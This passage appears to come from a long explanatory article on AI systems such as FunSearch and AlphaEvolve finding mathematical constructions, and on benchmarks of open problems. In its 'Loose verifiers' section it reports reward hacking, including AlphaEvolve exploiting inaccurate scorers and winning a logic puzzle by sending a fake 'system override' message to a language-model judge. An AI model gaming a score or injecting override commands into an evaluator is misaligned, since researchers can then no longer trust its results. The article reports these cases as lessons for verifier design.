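| One earlier program in the prompt instead of two | 1 of 5 |
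| One island instead of several | 0 of 5 |
| No evolution (always the original prompt) | 0 of 5 |
| No skeleton | 0 of 5 |
| StarCoder instead of Codey | 0 of 5 |
| Random changes to code, without a language model | 0 of 5 |

With five runs each, the difference between two successes and one means very little. The average scores are more informative, and they fell most when the researchers removed the skeleton or the evolution. StarCoder, an open model, still found sets large enough to beat Tyrrell's bound. Random changes did better than the researchers expected, but every run that used them stayed at least 240 words short of the complete set, even after more than 50 million programs. The researchers designed these changes with FunSearch's best programs in mind, so changes designed without that knowledge would probably have done worse.

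They also compared FunSearch with a SAT solver, running 1,024 copies of the solver for at least 50 hours on each problem. Without extra constraints, the solver found a complete set only for 9-letter words, while FunSearch found one for 12-letter words. With the constraints from Tyrrell's work, which he attributed partly to "a healthy dose of educated guesswork", the solver reached 11 letters. FunSearch reached 15 letters using a symmetry it had revealed. The solver was not given that symmetry, so the last comparison shows that FunSearch produced a better constraint, but not how far a solver could have gone with it.

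One experiment on admissible sets cost an estimated $800 to $1,400 and took two days on 15 graphics processors and five ordinary servers. Many university departments could have afforded this even in 2023.

### What people supplied

The most important idea was Edel's construction, because it turns a finite list of words into a bound for every dimension. People also chose the problem, wrote the verifier and decided to build the set with a greedy procedure. The model wrote only the priority function, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe as usually the hardest part to come up with.

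It is harder to say whether the search or the researchers deserve credit for the symmetry. Fewer than 1% of the complete 12-letter sets have it, but all three successful runs found a set that does, probably because the search preferred short programs and a symmetric set is easier to describe. The researchers had not asked for symmetry, but they had to notice it, state it generally and make it a rule for the next search. The increase from 2.2184 to 2.2202 therefore needed both the search and the people who studied its results.

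Zhai, Wei and colleagues (2025) supplied this kind of insight in advance in *X-evolve*. Their prompts told the language model that the score depends on relationships between positions at opposite ends of a word and between neighbouring positions, and the researchers found that this hint helped a great deal. In X-evolve, the language model writes a program with several adjustable parts, and an ordinary search then tries the combinations. One such program had about 10¹⁵ variants. The method needed up to a hundred times fewer calls to the language model than earlier systems and raised the bound to 2.2203 with 27-letter words.

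### Later records

Later work has improved the bound of 2.2202 several times. *Past and future of the cap set problem* (Croot, Lev and Pach, 2024) cites a manuscript by Eric Naslund that gives 2.2208, so FunSearch held the record for about a year at most. The newest bound is from *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets* (Lu, 2026).

| Date | Lower bound on the growth constant | Source |
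|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 2.217389 | Edel |
| 2023 | 2.2180 | Tyrrell, with a SAT solver |
| December 2023 | 2.2202 | Romera-Paredes and colleagues, with FunSearch |
| 2024 | 2.2208 | Naslund, in a manuscript |
| August 2025 | 2.2203 | Zhai and colleagues, with code evolution |
| September 2026 | 2.22175 | Naslund, in a public announcement |
| November 2026 | 2.22920 | Lu |

Lu's improvement over the previous record is more than three times as large as FunSearch's, and it comes mostly from a new construction. Earlier methods required every building block to be a cap set. Lu's blocks are seven-dimensional and contain lines, which leaves room for more points. They fit together so that any three points that add up to zero must follow the same arrangement of blocks, and a final step selects points within the blocks so that no lines remain. Each new bound makes this final step more efficient, which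 gives a slightly better bound, and nine rounds raised the figure from 2.22887 to 2.22921.

FunSearch still contributed to this result. Lu takes the 512-point set and deletes one coordinate, which makes 160 pairs of points coincide. The 160 resulting points form the core of one block and determine the other. The 512-point set still seems to hold the record in eight dimensions, since Zhai and colleagues matched it but did not beat it. A larger set may exist, because *New Method for Constructing Complete Cap Sets* (2026) gives the best upper limit as 771.

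Code evolution can also stall when a better example exists. A related problem is to find the largest region of a square, with opposite edges joined, whose points we can remove in some order so that no point is midway between two remaining ones when we remove it. Such regions give bounds for sets without three evenly spaced points. The best known region covered 7/24 of the square (about 0.2917). Adam Zsolt Wagner reported in November 2025 that AlphaEvolve had found many regions of about this size but none larger. Elsholtz and Roth (2026), in *A tower of reducible sets and new lower bounds*, then found one of about 0.2943 by changing the order in which they removed points. They also found a way to build good regions in each higher dimension from those in lower ones, which improved the bounds much more.

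### The upper bound

The whole space has 3ⁿ points. For decades, nobody knew whether the largest cap sets grow almost that fast or at a lower exponential rate. Before 2016, the best upper bound was roughly 3ⁿ divided by a little more than n, which still grows exponentially with base 3.

In May 2016 Ernie Croot, Vsevolod Lev and Péter Pál Pach found a new way to use polynomials on a similar problem with four digits instead of three. Within weeks Jordan Ellenberg and Dion Gijswijt independently adapted it to cap sets. Their joint paper, *On large subsets of $F_q^n$ with no three-term arithmetic progression* (2016), proved that the largest cap set has fewer than 2.756ⁿ points once n is large. Ellenberg later worked on FunSearch.

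Croot and colleagues' 2024 survey presents a version of the argument due to Terence Tao. Let S be a cap set in n dimensions, and for any three of its points x, y and z calculate, modulo 3,

f(x, y, z) = (1 − (x₁ + y₁ + z₁)²) × … × (1 − (xₙ + yₙ + zₙ)²).

Modulo 3, the squares of 1 and 2 are both 1, so each factor is 1 if the three digits add up to 0, and 0 otherwise. So f is 1 if the three points add up to zero, and 0 otherwise. Since S contains no line, f is 1 only when x, y and z are the same point.

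A *slice* is a function of one of the three points multiplied by a function of the other two. The proof counts in two ways how many slices must be added to make f.

- At least as many slices as S has points are necessary. A square table with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere can't be the sum of fewer simple tables than it has rows, where a simple table is a function of the row times a function of the column. Tao proved the three-way version of this fact.
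- If we multiply out f, every term has degree at most 2n. So in each term, the digits of x, y or z contribute degree at most 2n/3. We can put all the terms with the same low-degree part into one slice. If M is the number of possible low-degree parts, then 3M slices are enough.

S therefore has at most 3M points, where M is the number of products of x₁, …, xₙ in which each exponent is 0, 1 or 2 and the exponents add up to at most 2n/3. In eight dimensions the sum can be at most 5, and there are 1 + 8 + 36 + 112 + 266 + 504 = 927 such products. This gives a bound of 2,781 out of 6,561 points, much weaker than the bound of 771.

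The exponents average 1 over all 3ⁿ products, so the share of products whose exponents total 2n/3 or less shrinks exponentially as n grows, just as an unusually low average becomes rarer with more throws of a die. M therefore grows roughly as cⁿ, with c below 3. Zeilberger's *A Motivated Rendition of the Ellenberg-Gijswijt Gorgeous proof* (2016) gives the exact value of c as ∛(5589 + 891√33) / 8, or about 2.7551.

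### Why search raised only the lower bound

A single cap set proves a lower bound, and taking products of it extends that bound to every higher dimension. An upper bound on the growth rate has to cover every cap set in every dimension, and a bound proved in one dimension doesn't extend as well. Nine-dimensional space splits into three copies of eight-dimensional space, so an upper bound of 771 in eight dimensions gives 3 × 771 = 2,313 in nine. Each further dimension multiplies the bound by 3 again, so the base of the growth rate stays at 3 however good the starting value is. Computer search has lowered the nine-dimensional bound to 2,070, but extending it to ten dimensions still multiplies it by 3.

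FunSearch also needs a score that rises gradually. A cap set of 500 points scores higher than one of 490, so the system can build on it. Romera-Paredes and colleagues excluded theorem proving from the method's scope because it is unclear how to give a partial proof a useful score. The key step in 2016 was translating a question about sets of points into one about the degrees of polynomials, and a verifier would have had nothing to score until someone thought of that translation.

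The polynomial argument works equally well if x, y and z come from three different lists, provided that they add up to zero only when they occupy the same place in their lists. *Proof of a Conjecture of Kleinberg-Sawin-Speyer* (Pebody, 2016) completed a proof that lists with nearly 2.7551ⁿ entries exist for this looser problem. Any better upper bound for cap sets must therefore use the fact that the three lists are the same, which the polynomial argument does not use. The growth constant for cap sets lies between 2.2292 and 2.7551, and the upper bound has not improved since 2016.

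## AlphaEvolve's run on 67 mathematical problems

FunSearch's cap sets are evidence that evolving programs can work on a well-chosen problem, but they don't show how often it works. In November 2025 Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner reported the first large test, running FunSearch's successor, AlphaEvolve, on 67 problems. Their report includes the problems on which it failed, even those they had tried only briefly.

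### How AlphaEvolve differs from FunSearch

AlphaEvolve can rewrite hundreds of lines of code in any language, while FunSearch evolved 10 to 20 lines of Python. A few thousand samples from a strong language model can be enough, whereas FunSearch used millions from a small one. AlphaEvolve's prompts can include background on the problem and advice from experts. It can spend hours testing one program on many processors, while FunSearch needed a result within 20 minutes on one processor.

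Calling a language model takes far longer than changing one edge of a graph and rescoring it, so an ordinary search can test many more candidates if each call produces only one. Georgiev and colleagues avoided this problem with *search mode*, in which AlphaEvolve evolves programs that are themselves searches. Each program has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, and is scored on the best object it finds. One call to the model can therefore lead to millions of tests. The evolved programs are often hard to interpret, but people can still study the objects they find.

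In *generaliser mode*, AlphaEvolve evolves a program that must build a good object of any size, and scores it on its average over many sizes. In this mode it found small Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, in three-dimensional space over the integers modulo a prime p. For every p that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, its set has at most p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points. Two other Google systems then proved the formula and translated the proof into Lean. The result improves only slightly on the best earlier construction, whose bound had the same first two terms.

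For a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the team asked for a program that worked on grids of every size but scored it only on sizes that were perfect squares. The program was optimal for those sizes and unreliable for others.

### Results over the whole set

AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known result on 23 of the 67 problems and matched it on 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), which leaves eight where it fell short. Gómez-Serrano told the magazine that an expert might have obtained each result in a few months, while his team, often without being experts in the field, needed a day or two.

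The table sorts some of the results by kind of problem. The grouping is rough because several problems fit more than one row.

| Kind of problem | Improved | Matched | Fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth optimisation | Several inequalities about how a function overlaps with shifted copies of itself | Lowest known energy for up to 306 electrons on a sphere | An uncertainty principle (0.3216, against a record of 0.3102, where lower is better) |
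| Packing and geometry | 11 cubes in a larger cube; 593 spheres touching a central one in 11 dimensions, up from 592 | Seven cylinders that all touch one another | Some larger cases of packing squares in a square |
| Discrete construction | Grid points with no isosceles triangle | Best known dense three-way networks without a tetrahedron | ±1 sequences with small discrepancy (380 terms, against 1,160) |
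| Number theory | Small sets whose differences include every number up to n | Sets in which no two numbers differ by a square | An elementary lower bound on the number of primes (0.938, against 0.993) |

The 34% success rate is less remarkable than it would be for open problems in general, because these problems were not a random sample. Most could be turned into a search for an object with a good score, and AlphaEvolve was used only for bounds that such an object can prove. Some had already been solved, so AlphaEvolve could at best match the known result. The team also looked for counterexamples to about eight conjectures and found none, which may mean that the conjectures are true.

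Human help makes the rate harder to interpret. For the sets of differences, AlphaEvolve beat the record only after the team showed it code for a classical construction. The team deliberately made the prime-counting problem harder by not telling AlphaEvolve what it was working on. In another experiment, it improved greatly after the team told it only that a better construction was possible. Georgiev and colleagues say that experts in a subject always got better results from the system than other users did.

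### The 112 points

The clearest success was on the problem of choosing as many points as possible on a square grid so that no three form an isosceles triangle, including flat triangles in which one point lies midway between two others. On a 3 by 3 grid, the corners of a 1 by 2 rectangle meet this condition, because each corner is at distances 1, 2 and √5 from the other three.

The goal is to place as many points as possible on a square grid so that, for each point, the distances to all the others are different. The best known set on a 16 by 16 grid has 28 points, and the best on a 32 by 32 grid has 56. An earlier team that included Wagner therefore guessed that 112 points should fit on a 64 by 64 grid, but after many months they had found only 110. There are more than 10²²¹ ways to choose 112 points on the 64 by 64 grid, but it is easy to check whether a given choice works.

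Based on the earlier sets, Georgiev and colleagues told AlphaEvolve that the best set was probably close to having fourfold symmetry, that its two axes of symmetry might not cross at the centre of the grid, and that most of its points were probably near the edge. After a few days AlphaEvolve found a set of 112 points. On a 100 by 100 grid it raised the record from 160 to 164, which the team does not think is the maximum.

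The advice narrowed the search, and AlphaEvolve wrote programs to search what was left. In a similar problem, about points in a cube with no five on a sphere or plane, it beat an earlier search that had used faster hardware. Georgiev and colleagues think it succeeded by trying thousands of unusual search methods until one happened to work.

### The sequence that stopped at 380

AlphaEvolve did much worse on the case of the Erdős discrepancy problem that a SAT solver had settled in 2014. The goal is to find a long sequence of +1s and −1s in which, for every step d, the running total of terms d, 2d, 3d and so on stays between −2 and 2. The longest such sequence has 1,160 terms.

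The score was the number of terms before the first violation, plus a fraction that measured how many running totals exceeded the limit at the next term. Without advice, AlphaEvolve reached 200 terms before progress slowed. The team then suggested sequences that are multiplicative or nearly so. In a multiplicative sequence, the sign at position a × b is the product of the signs at a and b whenever a and b have no common factor, so the signs at primes and prime powers determine all the others. With this hint, AlphaEvolve reached 380 terms in the same time. That is more than the 344 terms possible for an exactly multiplicative sequence, but only about a third of the maximum for any sequence.

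One likely reason is that a sequence's length is a poor guide to whether it can be extended. The term at position 200 counts towards 12 running totals, one for each divisor of 200, and an early choice can make a violation unavoidable hundreds of terms later. A SAT solver can trace the violation back to the choices that caused it, but AlphaEvolve received only a number. The team thought advice to use a SAT solver might have helped, but ran out of time to try it.

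"Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale" reports that AlphaEvolve was most effective when the score rose smoothly as a candidate improved. For touching cylinders, a score based on the distances between the cylinders worked better than the team would have expected from a count of touching pairs. The paper also recommends running AlphaEvolve on many related problems at once, since a method that works for one size often works for others. It argues that AlphaEvolve excels at results that were already within reach but needed someone to find the right combination of standard ideas, and that it is probably the wrong tool where progress needs "genuinely new, deep insights".

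### Loose verifiers

A search that maximises a score will also exploit errors in how the score is calculated. Georgiev and colleagues call this the "cheating phenomenon", and it affected the first problem they tried, which was about a function's overlap with shifted copies of itself. Their verifier estimated the overlap from a limited number of points, and AlphaEvolve produced highly irregular functions for which the estimate was badly wrong and the scores impossibly high. The team later recommended restricting the search to functions made of flat steps of fixed width, which worked well on similar problems.

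A second error was in the geometry of the score. A network with a given share of all possible links must contain at least a certain share of all possible triangles. The graph of this minimum is a curve made of arches. The team asked for 100 networks, plotted each one as a point, joined the points with straight lines and rewarded a small area underneath. But a straight line between two points on an arch passes below the arch, so AlphaEvolve scored better than the proven optimum by spacing its points to cut off as much area as possible. When the team replaced the lines with a bound that holds for every network, AlphaEvolve converged to the correct curve.

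In a third case the weak point was another language model. In a logic puzzle, three guards, played by a cheap model, answered yes-or-no questions according to different rules about lying, and the score was the prize money won. Within minutes AlphaEvolve found a strategy that should always have won the top prize of $110, but it averaged only $83 because the model often misunderstood the complicated questions. After more rounds, the winning program used a message announcing a system override that required the guard to tell the truth. This won $110 every time but no longer solved the puzzle.

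Surprising scores do not always come from errors in the verifier. For an inequality about the roots of polynomials, the team thought they knew exactly which constants were valid, but AlphaEvolve's results contradicted them. They realised that they had not fully used the condition that the roots add up to zero. Another mathematician later proved the corrected inequalities.

### Multiplying 4 by 4 matrices

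AlphaEvolve's best-known result came before the 67-problem study, in *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the Google DeepMind paper that introduced the system. The usual way to multiply two 4 by 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found how to multiply 2 by 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and using his method twice handles the 4 by 4 case with 49. In 2022 AlphaTensor, an earlier Google DeepMind system that treated the search as a game, reached 47, but only for arithmetic modulo 2. AlphaEvolve found a method with 48 that works for complex numbers.

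An older method by Shmuel Winograd also uses 48 multiplications, but it requires x × y to equal y × x, which is true of numbers but not of matrices. Strassen's and AlphaEvolve's methods don't require this, so they still work when each entry is itself a block of a larger matrix, and we can apply them again inside each block. For large n by n matrices, the number of steps then grows like n to the power 2.79 with AlphaEvolve's method and 2.81 with Strassen's.

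The result is a witness, since anyone can multiply out the 48 products and check that they combine into the right answer. In June 2025 Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic converted it to a version that needs only rational numbers, which removed its main limitation. The practical gain is small, about 2% fewer multiplications per level of recursion, before counting additions. Theorists already knew methods with exponents near 2.37, though these are faster only for matrices of impractical size.

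### Simpler systems on the same problems

Google DeepMind's *alphaevolve repository of problems* contains the prompts, verifiers and evolved programs for all 67 problems, but not AlphaEvolve itself. Outsiders can therefore check the results, but they have to use other systems to test how much the method contributes.

*AlphaResearch* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) added a filter to the usual loop. A small model, trained on peer reviews from a machine-learning conference, discarded weak ideas before the system turned them into programs. On eight test problems, the system beat the best human results on two, tied them on two and fell short on four. Both wins were on versions of the same circle-packing problem, with 26 and 32 circles.

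They also compared it with the open-source systems OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. It beat OpenEvolve on four problems and ShinkaEvolve on three of those four. None of the three systems made progress on the two tied problems, one of which was to find sets of numbers with more sums than differences.

In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested whether evolution was needed by comparing two simpler methods with ShinkaEvolve, an evolutionary system. The first and simpler method asks a language model for many independent programs and keeps the best one. The second shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran without errors, regardless of score. On nine of AlphaEvolve's problems, with a budget of $20 per problem, the first method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four and the second on six.

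The formulation of the problem mattered more than the search method. On the uncertainty principle, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3521, as did AlphaEvolve. When the researchers rewrote the problem to cover a larger class of functions, all three reached 0.3482. Georgiev and colleagues similarly lowered AlphaEvolve's result from 0.3521 to 0.3216 by describing the functions differently. Expert hints in the prompt also helped. On circle packing, ShinkaEvolve found the best known value in all three runs with hints, but in only one of three without them.

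These results count against the idea that such systems work because of elaborate evolution, but they come from small budgets and a single ShinkaEvolve run per problem. On the kissing number problem in 11 dimensions, none of the $20 methods got beyond 438 spheres, while AlphaEvolve reached 593 with more expert knowledge and probably a much larger budget.

### Sums, differences and the exponent 2

One of the 67 problems has since been solved completely, so we can measure how far search had got. It concerns a finite set A of whole numbers, the set A + A of all sums of two members, and the set A − A of all differences. There are usually more differences than sums, because 5 + 3 and 3 + 5 are equal but 5 − 3 and 3 − 5 are not. For example, the set {0, 1, 3} has six sums and seven differences.

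The question is how far the number of sums can exceed the number of differences. For a set A, σ is the number of sums divided by the size of A, and δ is the number of differences divided by the size of A. The problem is to find the smallest exponent c such that σ is at most δᶜ for every set. A classical theorem shows that c is at most 2, and any single set gives a lower bound of log σ / log δ.

| Date | Source | Lower bound on c |
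|---|---|---|
| 1973 | Freiman and Pigarev | 1.0598 |
| 2013 | Penman and Wells | 1.1259 |
| November 2025 | AlphaEvolve | 1.1219 |
| April 2026 | SimpleTES, another system of this type | 1.1449 |
| July 2026 | Lin and Li | 2 |

Lin and Li (2026), in *Settling the Optimal Exponent Relating Sumsets and Difference Sets*, proved that the exponent, defined as in Georgiev and colleagues' paper, is exactly 2. Georgiev and colleagues had compared AlphaEvolve's bound with the 1973 value, but Penman and Wells already had a better bound than AlphaEvolve's, so the apparent improvement was not a record. In 2026, general coding agents scored up to 1.1207, almost as high as AlphaEvolve.

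Lin and Li's construction starts with the digits 0, 1, 2, 4, 5 and 9 in base 12. If we ignore carrying, sums of two of these digits give all 12 possible digits, while differences give every digit except 6. Let Y be the set of all d-digit numbers that use only these six digits. The sums of its members cover every d-digit ending, but its differences cover a share that shrinks towards zero as d grows. By itself, Y gives an exponent of only about 1.05, because Y also shrinks as a share of all d-digit numbers. The rest of the construction makes the contrast between sums and differences count for much more:

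1. Arrange numbers in a table with s² rows and 12ᵈ columns. A number's row is its remainder after division by s², and its column is its remainder after division by 12ᵈ. For a suitable s, each number from 0 up to the size of the table has its own cell, and adding two numbers adds their rows and columns separately.
2. Fill row 0 completely. Choose 2s − 2 other rows so that every row number is the sum of two chosen ones, counting row 0, and so that the negative of a chosen row is also chosen. In each of these rows, include only the columns in Y. If d is large enough, they add almost nothing to the size of the set, which is about one full row.
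3. Look at the sums. Any row can be reached by adding two chosen rows, and sums from Y fill every column. The sums therefore fill all s² rows, so σ is about s².
4. Look at the differences. Subtraction involving row 0 fills only the 2s − 1 chosen rows. The other rows contain only differences from Y, which are a tiny share of the columns. So δ is about 2s.

The exponent is then roughly log(s²) / log(2s), which approaches 2 as s grows, though no single set reaches 2. For s = 1,025 this estimate is 1.82, but the proven bound is 1.54 because converting remainders to ordinary whole numbers loses some constant factors.

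AlphaEvolve's set had 309 members, 271 of them consecutive and the other 38 scattered. In hindsight, this looks a little like Lin and Li's construction, which has a full row and sparse rows. But their smallest set with a proven bound above AlphaEvolve's has more than 10¹⁴² members, so no verifier that lists the members could score it.

Lin and Li reached the same limit. Their AI research agent, Hyra, developed with Tencent's Hy3 model, first searched for sets a program could list and raised its best value from about 1.14 to 1.21. They then let it propose constructions and supporting arguments in ordinary language, which another model judged. After about 24 hours, it had found the construction used in the proof. The other model's judgments only guided the search, and Lin and Li checked and corrected the argument themselves. They also used a language model to produce a Lean proof.

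The ingredients were standard, so the problem is the kind that Georgiev and colleagues thought suited AlphaEvolve. Requiring every candidate to be a set small enough to list had held the search back.

The Katz–Tao exponent limits how many different values of x − y a collection of pairs (x, y) can have when x, y and x + y each take few values. Its exact value is still unknown. AlphaEvolve improved the lower bound of 1.77898 only in the eighth decimal place. *A New Record for the Katz-Tao Sum-Difference Exponent* (2026) lowered the upper bound to about 1.82635, using checkable certificates produced by an AI system called *CASPAC*. Katz and Tao had proved an upper bound of 11/6 (about 1.83333) in 1999.

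## Trials on fixed lists of open problems

The team that ran AlphaEvolve chose its 67 problems, and most of them suited the system. In 2026 several groups instead fixed a list of research problems and ran AI systems on all of them under the same rules. Success rates range from 0% to at least 60%, and much of the difference comes from how people chose the problems.

### The Erdős problems

Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, and in 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them at erdosproblems.com. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the site listed 1,217 problems in September 2026, of which 652 were open. Some of the problems are central to whole areas of mathematics, while others had attracted little attention and were solved with modest effort by a person or a machine.

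By the end of 2025 many people were trying AI systems on the list and logging their attempts. One database of these attempts put the success rate at one to two percent. Bloom has criticised using the whole list to measure AI. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that many of the problems AI had solved were obscure, and that mathematicians had forgotten them until the website made them popular. The solutions were often simple variations on well-known techniques. Bloom makes an exception for three famous problems, including the unit distance conjecture, which an OpenAI model disproved in May 2026.

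A solver may also "solve" a problem whose answer is already published. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a range of cases where, at one end, a model repeats a proof from its training data. Towards the other, it combines known results in a way that would count as real research if a person did it. They say it can be hard to tell where a given solution lies on this range.

The wording of a problem can also make it unclear whether it has been solved. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-searching agent on all 353 Erdős statements that volunteers had translated into Lean, and it settled nine, or 2.5%. The nine statements belong to seven problems, only four of which are clearly solved. One of the others asks about the "density" of a set. The agent disproved the statement under one definition of density and proved it under another, and it is still open under a third.

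### Sixty-eight problems at $300 each

Adamczewski, of Epoch AI, and Bloom built their benchmark to avoid these difficulties. Bloom picked 68 conjectures, all open in August 2026, that he thought especially interesting and hard. Each had to be important enough that a person who settled it could publish the result in a high-level journal. He estimated that AI had by then solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre.

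The choice of problems is subjective, as Bloom says. Seven of them concern Sidon sets, a favourite subject of his. In a Sidon set, all sums of two members are different. The list counts one famous problem three times. The problem is to find the fewest colours needed to paint the plane so that points exactly one unit apart always have different colours. The answer is 5, 6 or 7, and the list has a separate conjecture for each.

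A single finite example could settle only a minority of the 68 problems. One of these is whether the order of every finite projective plane is a power of a prime, which generalizes the question about order 10. One plane of any other order would show that the answer is no, but showing that it is yes would mean ruling out infinitely many orders.

For that reason the benchmark accepts only Lean proofs. A model can prove either the conjecture or its negation, so a problem can be solved even if its conjecture is false. A checking program accepts the answer only if it proves exactly the given statement from Lean's standard axioms. However, a model may find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean. For example, the written proof for the unit distance problem has 18 pages, while a later Lean version has 1.2 million lines of code, mostly because the proof relies on a deep theorem that the Lean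 library lacked.

Epoch AI tested five systems on 68 conjectures. Each system got one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. The systems could write and run programs and search 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022, but they had no internet access. GPT-6 Astra, in a version that OpenAI had not yet released, settled two of the conjectures, or 3%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol settled none.

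Astra also disproved a third conjecture in that run, but Epoch AI did not count it. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI metered the model's spending at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates. Astra's actual prices turned out to be about twice as high, which put the cost of the third solution at $405.

### What more attempts achieved

Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and different set-ups. These brought the total to five.

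| Problem | Question | Answer | Successful attempts | Cheapest solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If all subsets of a set of n whole numbers have different sums, must its largest member be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ? | No | 2 of 4 | $405 |
| 74 | Can a graph need infinitely many colours if every small piece of it is almost two-colourable, however strictly we define "almost"? | No | 6 of 6 | $47 |
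| 126 | Do the sums of pairs from a set of n numbers have far more than log n different prime factors between them? | Yes | 4 of 4 | $154 |
| 548 | Does a graph with enough lines contain every tree of a given size? | Yes | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Can the number of lines that a graph may have without containing a certain two-colourable pattern grow like n to any rational power from 1 up to 2? | Yes | 1 of 3 | $617 |

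Astra solved two of the problems, 74 and 126, every time. Adamczewski and Bloom think its six answers to problem 74 contain three different arguments, and its four answers to problem 126 also contain three. Problems with several short solutions were probably easier than people had thought.

Of the other 63 conjectures, Epoch AI tried 56 between two and five times each, 172 attempts in all, and none succeeded. If the average chance of success had been even 2% per attempt, all 172 would have failed only about 3% of the time. Spending more money helped a little. The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000 and produced two solutions, at $10,000 each. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000 and produced five, at about $44,000 each.

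None of the five solutions is a witness that a simple program could check. Problem 1, which Erdős posed around 1931, shows why. The sets {1, 2, 4, 8} and {3, 5, 6, 7} each have 16 subsets with 16 different sums. The largest member is 8/16 of 2⁴ in the first set and 7/16 in the second. If we double every member of such a set of n numbers and include 1 as a new member, the n + 1 numbers also have different subset sums, and the largest is the same fraction of 2ⁿ⁺¹. So one good set gives a bound for all larger n, much as one cap set does for higher dimensions.

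A search can therefore lower the fraction step by step, and before 2026 the best construction had reached about 0.22. But Erdős had asked whether the fraction can get as close to zero as we like, and finding a single set can't settle that. Astra proved that it can by using linear algebra to build an infinite sequence of sets.

Problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962, has a proof that Adamczewski and Bloom call surprisingly short and elegant. It says that a graph with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 lines contains every tree on k points. (A tree is a connected network without loops.) For k = 3 this is easy, because with more than n/2 lines, two of them must share a point, and together they form the only tree on three points. Astra's proof of the general case counts one quantity in two ways:

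1. Put the points in every possible order, and each time count the neighbours of the point that comes first. Each point comes first in (n − 1)! orders, so a graph with m lines gives a total of 2m(n − 1)!.
2. Show by induction on the size of the tree that if the graph does not contain it, the total is at most (k − 2)n!.
3. Compare the two. A graph without the tree has at most (k − 2)n/2 lines.

This is insight in the sense that a new argument makes testing graphs unnecessary, although a machine found the argument in one of three attempts.

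### From five to seventeen

According to the benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 conjectures had been solved by 29 October 2026, two months after launch. The count includes solutions by anyone, human or machine. Astra found five of them in Epoch AI's first tests. In October, OpenAI released more than 700 proofs, which solved many of the 68.

We can't compare this 25% with the 3% at launch, because Astra's 3% came from one attempt per problem at a fixed price, while the later figure counts every success by anyone at any cost. The later successes do show that the 172 failures, which came from one model with one kind of set-up, were a poor guide to how hard the problems were. Twelve of the 63 conjectures that Astra had failed to settle were settled within two months, including at least five of the 56 it had tried repeatedly.

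The benchmark will also become harder to interpret. Once a proof is public, later models may learn it in training. This had not happened as of late October, because every model Epoch AI had tested had a training data cutoff in June or earlier, before any of the solutions existed. Later comparisons will have to leave out the solved problems, so the remaining ones will be harder on average.

### Problems that people had already solved

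Every First Proof problem has a reachable answer, because its contributors had already solved each one with a short proof. In the second batch, in June 2026, four AI systems submitted 39 solutions to ten problems. Thirty experts judged the solutions for correctness, novelty, clarity and citations, without knowing which system had written them. Two or three experts read each solution.

The best system solved six of the ten problems according to *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026), and six or seven according to *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026). The uncertainty may come from borderline grades, since the referees could ask for minor or major revisions instead of rejecting a flawed proof.

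Three of the ten problems got no passing answer from any system, although they too had short proofs, so the length of the shortest proof was not the only obstacle. But ten problems are a small sample, and Adamczewski and Bloom suspect that such problems may no longer be hard enough for the newest systems.

The 60% on First Proof and the 3% on the Erdős problems come from tests only three months apart, and the later test used newer models. First Proof used problems that one expert had recently solved, and human referees read the answers in ordinary prose. The Erdős test used problems that many experts had failed to solve, and it also required a Lean proof. A forecast for an open problem therefore depends heavily on which list the problem resembles.

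### Problems with a checkable answer

Every problem in *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, the Epoch AI collection that includes the book Ramsey numbers, requires a solution that a verifier can check, such as a graph, a polynomial or an algorithm. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, it is typically infeasible to find the solution by brute force but feasible to check it. The collection had 50 problems at the end of July 2026.

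Labels describe each problem's field and the kind of answer it needs, such as "Construction - Finite" or "Record Breaking". Another label rates its importance on a four-level scale, from "moderately interesting" to "breakthrough". To count as moderately interesting, a problem must be at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams must have worked on it. Epoch AI usually runs each new flagship model on every problem four times, with web search.

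The first solution came in March 2026. Will Brian and Paul Larson had published a conjecture about hypergraphs (networks whose links can join more than two points) in 2019 and had failed several times to prove it. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* credits Kevin Barreto and Liam Price with eliciting a solution from GPT-5.4 Pro. In Epoch AI's later tests, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 solved it at least some of the time. Brian planned to publish the solution and thought it might lead to further work.

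Epoch AI removed the problem at the end of July because it decided the problem had not been notable enough to include. It had removed another problem in March for a similar reason, also after an AI system had produced a solution. Both decisions are defensible, but removing easier problems from a list after AI solves them will make AI look weaker than it is.

Other changes affect the denominator. Epoch AI dropped two problems because their verifiers might have rejected correct answers, and a third because it was no longer confident that a small enough counterexample exists. It estimates that between 10% and 40% of the problems have no solution that a verifier could accept. Its website has not shown failed attempts since June 2026. The collection is better for learning which kinds of problem AI can solve than for calculating a success rate.

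In August three more problems fell:

- *The Mathieu group M23.* The task was to find a polynomial with rational coefficients whose roots have exactly the symmetries of this group. Huang and colleagues solved it with help from AI, and one of them said it would be "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the human and the machine reasoning.
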